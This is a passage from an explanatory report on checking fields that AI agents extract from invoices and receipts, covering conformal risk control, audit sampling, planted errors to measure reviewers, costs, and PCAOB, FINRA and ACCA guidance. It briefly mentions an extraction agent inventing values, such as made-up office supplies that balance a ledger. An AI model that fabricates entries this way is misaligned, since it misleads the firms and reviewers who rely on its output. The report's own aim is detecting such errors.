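*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extended the idea from right-or-wrong outcomes to other measures of loss. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem, the expected loss stays at or below *α* if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the loss never increases as the setting becomes more cautious, and the labelled and new data are exchangeable. Exchangeable means roughly that the new documents could have come from the same shuffled pile as the labelled ones.

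The error rate among released fields can break the second condition. If a stricter threshold cuts the number of released fields from 100 to 50 but leaves the same two errors, the rate doubles from 2% to 4%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can still hold if the chosen threshold is stable, meaning it depends little on any single labelled item. Jin and colleagues use another method, Learn Then Test, which tests each candidate threshold and gives a guarantee with a stated level of confidence.

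The amount of work saved depends heavily on the kind of guarantee. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested several kinds on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Automatic scoring counted only 49% of the fields as right. The target error rate among released fields was 10%, and Gurram repeated each test on 40 random divisions of the receipts.

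| Guarantee | Fields released | Errors among released fields | Tests that exceeded 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, if errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, adjusted for errors that cluster within receipts | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, if only whole receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The method in the top row met its target on average but missed it in almost half of the tests. A firm that sets its threshold only once can't rely on that average and could easily end up above 10%. The method in the bottom row uses the most realistic assumption, but it released nothing in nearly half of the tests. Part of the drop after the top row comes from a simpler score, so the stricter guarantees account for somewhat less of it than the table suggests.

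Clustering matters because 20 fields from one crumpled receipt provide less evidence than 20 from different receipts. Gurram estimates that clustering roughly halved the effective amount of labelled data. Using the same fields to train the score and to set the threshold did more damage. When Gurram did this, the system released 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of these were wrong and 95% of the tests missed the target. Using separate documents for the two steps fixes this.

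Three people also judged 149 released fields by hand and found two wrong, or 1.3%, although the automatic scoring had put the error rate near 10%. Gurram attributes the difference to overly strict scoring, since 21% of the fields marked wrong on these receipts were correct. Correcting for that would lower the rate only to about 8%, so either the scoring was wrong more often among released fields or something else explains the rest.

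#### What a new layout does

When a supplier redesigns its invoice, the data are no longer exchangeable, so the error rate guaranteed by the threshold may no longer hold. Suppose 0.5% of released fields are wrong on familiar layouts and 10% on the new one. If the new layout makes up a fifth of the batch, the overall error rate is 2.4%.

Jin's score partly protects against this. When the index contains no similar pages, the score is based instead on where the field appears across all documents, which normally lowers it. Jin and colleagues argue that the system will therefore send new layouts to a person, and that a layout becomes familiar after a few documents. This is plausible, but the statistical guarantee does not cover it. A safer rule is to review the first few invoices in any new layout completely, whatever their scores.

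Kotte tested larger changes by setting a threshold on one collection of language tasks and using it on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. The models got 40% to 84% of the new tasks wrong, and none of the tasks involved invoices, so the result doesn't show how often a new invoice layout would cause a failure. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to changing data, but Kotte notes that no such adjustment can reduce the share of outputs sent to review below the required minimum.

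A monitor that received the correct answer for every item, including those it had held back, never missed the target in the same 16 runs. Kotte also proves that receiving answers only for released items is not enough under arbitrary change. Firms usually have the opposite gap, because people review only the fields the system holds back.

### Why unflagged fields still need a random sample

Checking a random sample of released fields fills part of that gap, because it can catch errors that pass every rule and get a good score, such as the invented office supplies that made the ledger balance. If a share *p* of released fields is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a sample of 300 with no errors gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. For samples with no errors, this bound is approximately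 3 divided by the sample size.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives a similar example, in which an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true deviation rate above 5% is acceptably low. The approximation also gives 5% (3/60).

The example batch had an error rate of 1% before anyone checked it, so a clean sample of 300 fields, which gives a bound of 1%, is only weak evidence that the earlier checks reduced errors. A bound of 0.1% requires a clean sample of about 3,000 fields. A firm could collect these over ten batches, as long as the agent and the documents stay much the same. Both bounds assume that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only 80% of errors, the 1% bound rises to about 1.25%.

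How the firm spreads the sample matters too. Suppose all 400 wrong fields are in ten invented invoices. If the reviewer checks one field on each of 300 invoices, the chance of missing all ten is about 3%. If the reviewer checks every field on eight invoices, which covers slightly more fields, the chance of missing all ten is about 92%. The first plan takes 3.75 hours and the second about half an hour.

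The sample should start from the source documents, because a sample of spreadsheet rows can't include a row the agent left out. The PCAOB standard makes the same point about omitted transactions. Jin and colleagues note that financial institutions already have to check samples of the items they process, including automatically approved ones, and that these checks provide new labels for updating the score.

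*Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes an alternative to sampling in which software tests every statement and people review the exceptions. This removes the risk that a sample happens to leave out the statements with errors. The software may still miss some errors, so it would be useful for people to also check a random sample of the statements that passed.

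#### Sampling by money value

Auditors can also give larger amounts a higher chance of selection, which the PCAOB standard lists as sampling "with probability proportional to size". Suppose the 1,000 invoices have a recorded value of $900,000. The auditor lists them with a running total and, from a random starting point, selects the invoice containing each 9,000th dollar, making 100 selections. An $882 invoice has about a 10% chance of being selected, and any invoice of $9,000 or more is always selected. If all the selected invoices are right, the 95% upper bound for overstatement is about 3% of the money, or $27,000.

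The method is good at finding inflated amounts but often misses amounts that are too low. If an agent enters an $88,200 invoice as $882, the error makes the invoice unlikely to appear in the sample. The sample is also likely to miss a wrong bank account number on a small invoice. A firm that uses this method therefore still needs an ordinary random sample to catch such errors.

### Planted errors to measure the reviewer

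The review rule depends on the reviewer's detection rate, which the firm can estimate by planting errors. Counting corrections isn't enough, because the firm doesn't know how many errors the reviewer missed. A manager changes some values in copies of the records, adds the copies to the normal review queue and keeps a list of the changes. If the reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. If the reviewer also corrected 160 real errors, there were probably about 200 in total, so about 40 remain.

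The estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The agent's own past mistakes are good errors to plant, particularly values it invented for fields that the document lacks. Frequent planted errors can make reviewers more alert than usual, so planting a few at a time gives a fairer estimate. The manager must remove every planted error before the records reach the ledger.

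*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes recording four outcomes of review: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct value, or passes an unclear case to someone else. In ordinary work, an accepted error looks like a correct approval, and planting known errors is one way to tell them apart. The paper also recommends showing the reviewer the value next to the exact text and its place on the page, along with any failed consistency check.

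### One workflow for 1,000 invoices

The next table combines these steps for the example batch of 40,000 fields, 400 of which are wrong. All the numbers are illustrative assumptions. "Undetected errors" are errors that nobody has reported, flagged or corrected, plus any that a reviewer has wrongly approved.

| Stage | Assumed result | Fields a person checks | Undetected errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
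| 1. Failure reporting | The agent reports 120 fields as missing or unreadable; it would have invented values for 80 of them | 120 | 320 |
| 2. Software checks | They flag 160 wrong fields and 200 correct ones | 360 | 160 |
| 3. Risk score | It flags 40 wrong fields and 400 correct ones | 440 | 120 |
| 4. Review against the highlighted source | The reviewer settles all 120 reported fields correctly and finds 80% of the 200 flagged errors | The 920 fields above | 160 |
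| 5. Random audit | The reviewer checks 300 of the 39,080 unflagged fields, each on a different invoice, and finds one error | 300 | 159 |
| 6. Correction of the cause | The error came from a supplier's new layout and recurs on 19 other invoices | 19 | 140 |

The number of undetected errors rises at stage 4 because the reviewer approves 40 flagged fields that are wrong. At stage 5, the audit has an almost even chance of finding nothing. When it does find an error, tracing the cause can help much more than correcting one field. Here, it lets the firm fix 19 more errors and prevent similar ones in the next batch, for example by adding a rule for that supplier's layout.

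At 45 seconds per field, the workflow takes about 15.5 hours and costs $620. A full review without the earlier stages takes 67 hours and costs about $2,670, but at the same 80% detection rate it leaves 80 errors instead of 140. The firm would pay about $2,050 more to remove 60 more errors, or about $34 each. If a missed error costs $100, the full review is the better choice.

The threshold of 0.625% applies when a reviewer opens an invoice to check one field, which takes 45 seconds. In a full review, each field takes only 6 seconds, or about $0.07, so the threshold falls to about 0.08%. About 0.3% of the unflagged fields are wrong, so they are worth checking in a full review but not one at a time. A firm should therefore first decide whether to review whole invoices, and then apply the rule to single fields.

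The detection rate could reverse the result. A quarter of the flagged fields in the selective workflow are wrong, compared with 1% of all fields in a full review, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. If the full review catches 70% of errors, it leaves 120 and removes 20 more than the selective workflow, at a cost of about $102 for each extra error. At 65%, it removes no more than the selective workflow. The firm would need to plant errors in both kinds of queue to find out which case applies. These comparisons leave out the cost of the software, the time for corrections and any correct values that reviewers change by mistake.

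### What auditors, regulators and accountants ask for

The PCAOB standard is the most detailed of the three documents compared here, although it applies to auditors of financial statements and does not bind a company that processes its own invoices. It requires auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to cause a material error on its own. Every other item should have a chance of selection. Auditors must project the errors in the sample to the population it was drawn from. If the sample is every twentieth item and contains $3,000 of overstatement, the projected total is $60,000. They should then consider the nature and cause of the errors, as in the last stage of the workflow.

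FINRA regulates American brokerage firms, and the *GenAI* section of its annual oversight report lists summarising and extracting information as the most common use of generative AI among its member firms. FINRA suggests that firms test their systems for accuracy, keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people review outputs and check regularly for errors. The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that this edition, published on 9 December 2025, is the first to discuss the risks of agents. For agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider where to place human oversight and how to track what the agent does. These suggestions create no new rules, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision still apply.

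Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, wrote about which AI outputs people should check in the magazine of the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) in August 2026. The article is one practitioner's advice, not an ACCA standard. For routine work such as matching transactions, Ghani recommends reviewing the matches the system made with high confidence as well as the items it held back. For reports, Ghani recommends verifying the inputs and sources by hand and checking whether the figures make sense together. Ghani cites a report that EY Canada withdrew in May 2026. Its summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, with at most half of them unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at over $200 billion.

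| Part of the workflow | PCAOB | FINRA | Ghani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of flagged or held items | Not specific to AI output | Human review of outputs | Review of all held transactions |
| Checks on released items | Representative sample | Regular checks for errors | Review of high-confidence matches |
| Full check of the costliest items | Required where sampling risk is not justified | Not specified | Not specified |
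| Tracing the cause | Nature and cause of errors | Logs and model versions | Not specified |

None of the three sets an acceptable error rate for AI output or asks for planted errors. A firm that reviewed only flagged fields would fall short of Ghani's advice and would struggle to show that it had followed FINRA's suggestion to check regularly for errors.

### When to check everything

Some errors are so costly that no realistic score can justify skipping the check. If a wrong drug dose or a missed court deadline costs $10,000, the break-even error rate for a $0.50 check is 0.00625%, or one in 16,000. To show that a group of fields has an error rate that low, a firm would have to check about 48,000 of them and find no errors, which could take as much work as checking the fields it wanted to release.

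The rule also uses average losses, which suits a firm that processes thousands of small invoices better than a patient or a small business, for whom one error could do harm that savings elsewhere can't make up for. The PCAOB standard treats sampling similarly. If the cost of a full examination and the consequences of a wrong decision do not justify accepting some uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data".

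A person can check every document but review only the fields that need it. Checking just the bank account number on all 1,000 invoices takes 12.5 hours and costs $500, less than a fifth of the cost of reviewing every field. If one wrong payment costs $5,000, preventing one covers the cost of this check for ten batches of this size.

A full check can still miss errors. According to the PCAOB standard, an auditor may examine every transaction and still fail to recognise a misstatement. For fields where an error would do the most harm, a second person can type the value from the source without seeing the agent's version, as in double data entry. This takes longer than approving a highlighted value, but it prevents an invented number from influencing the person checking.
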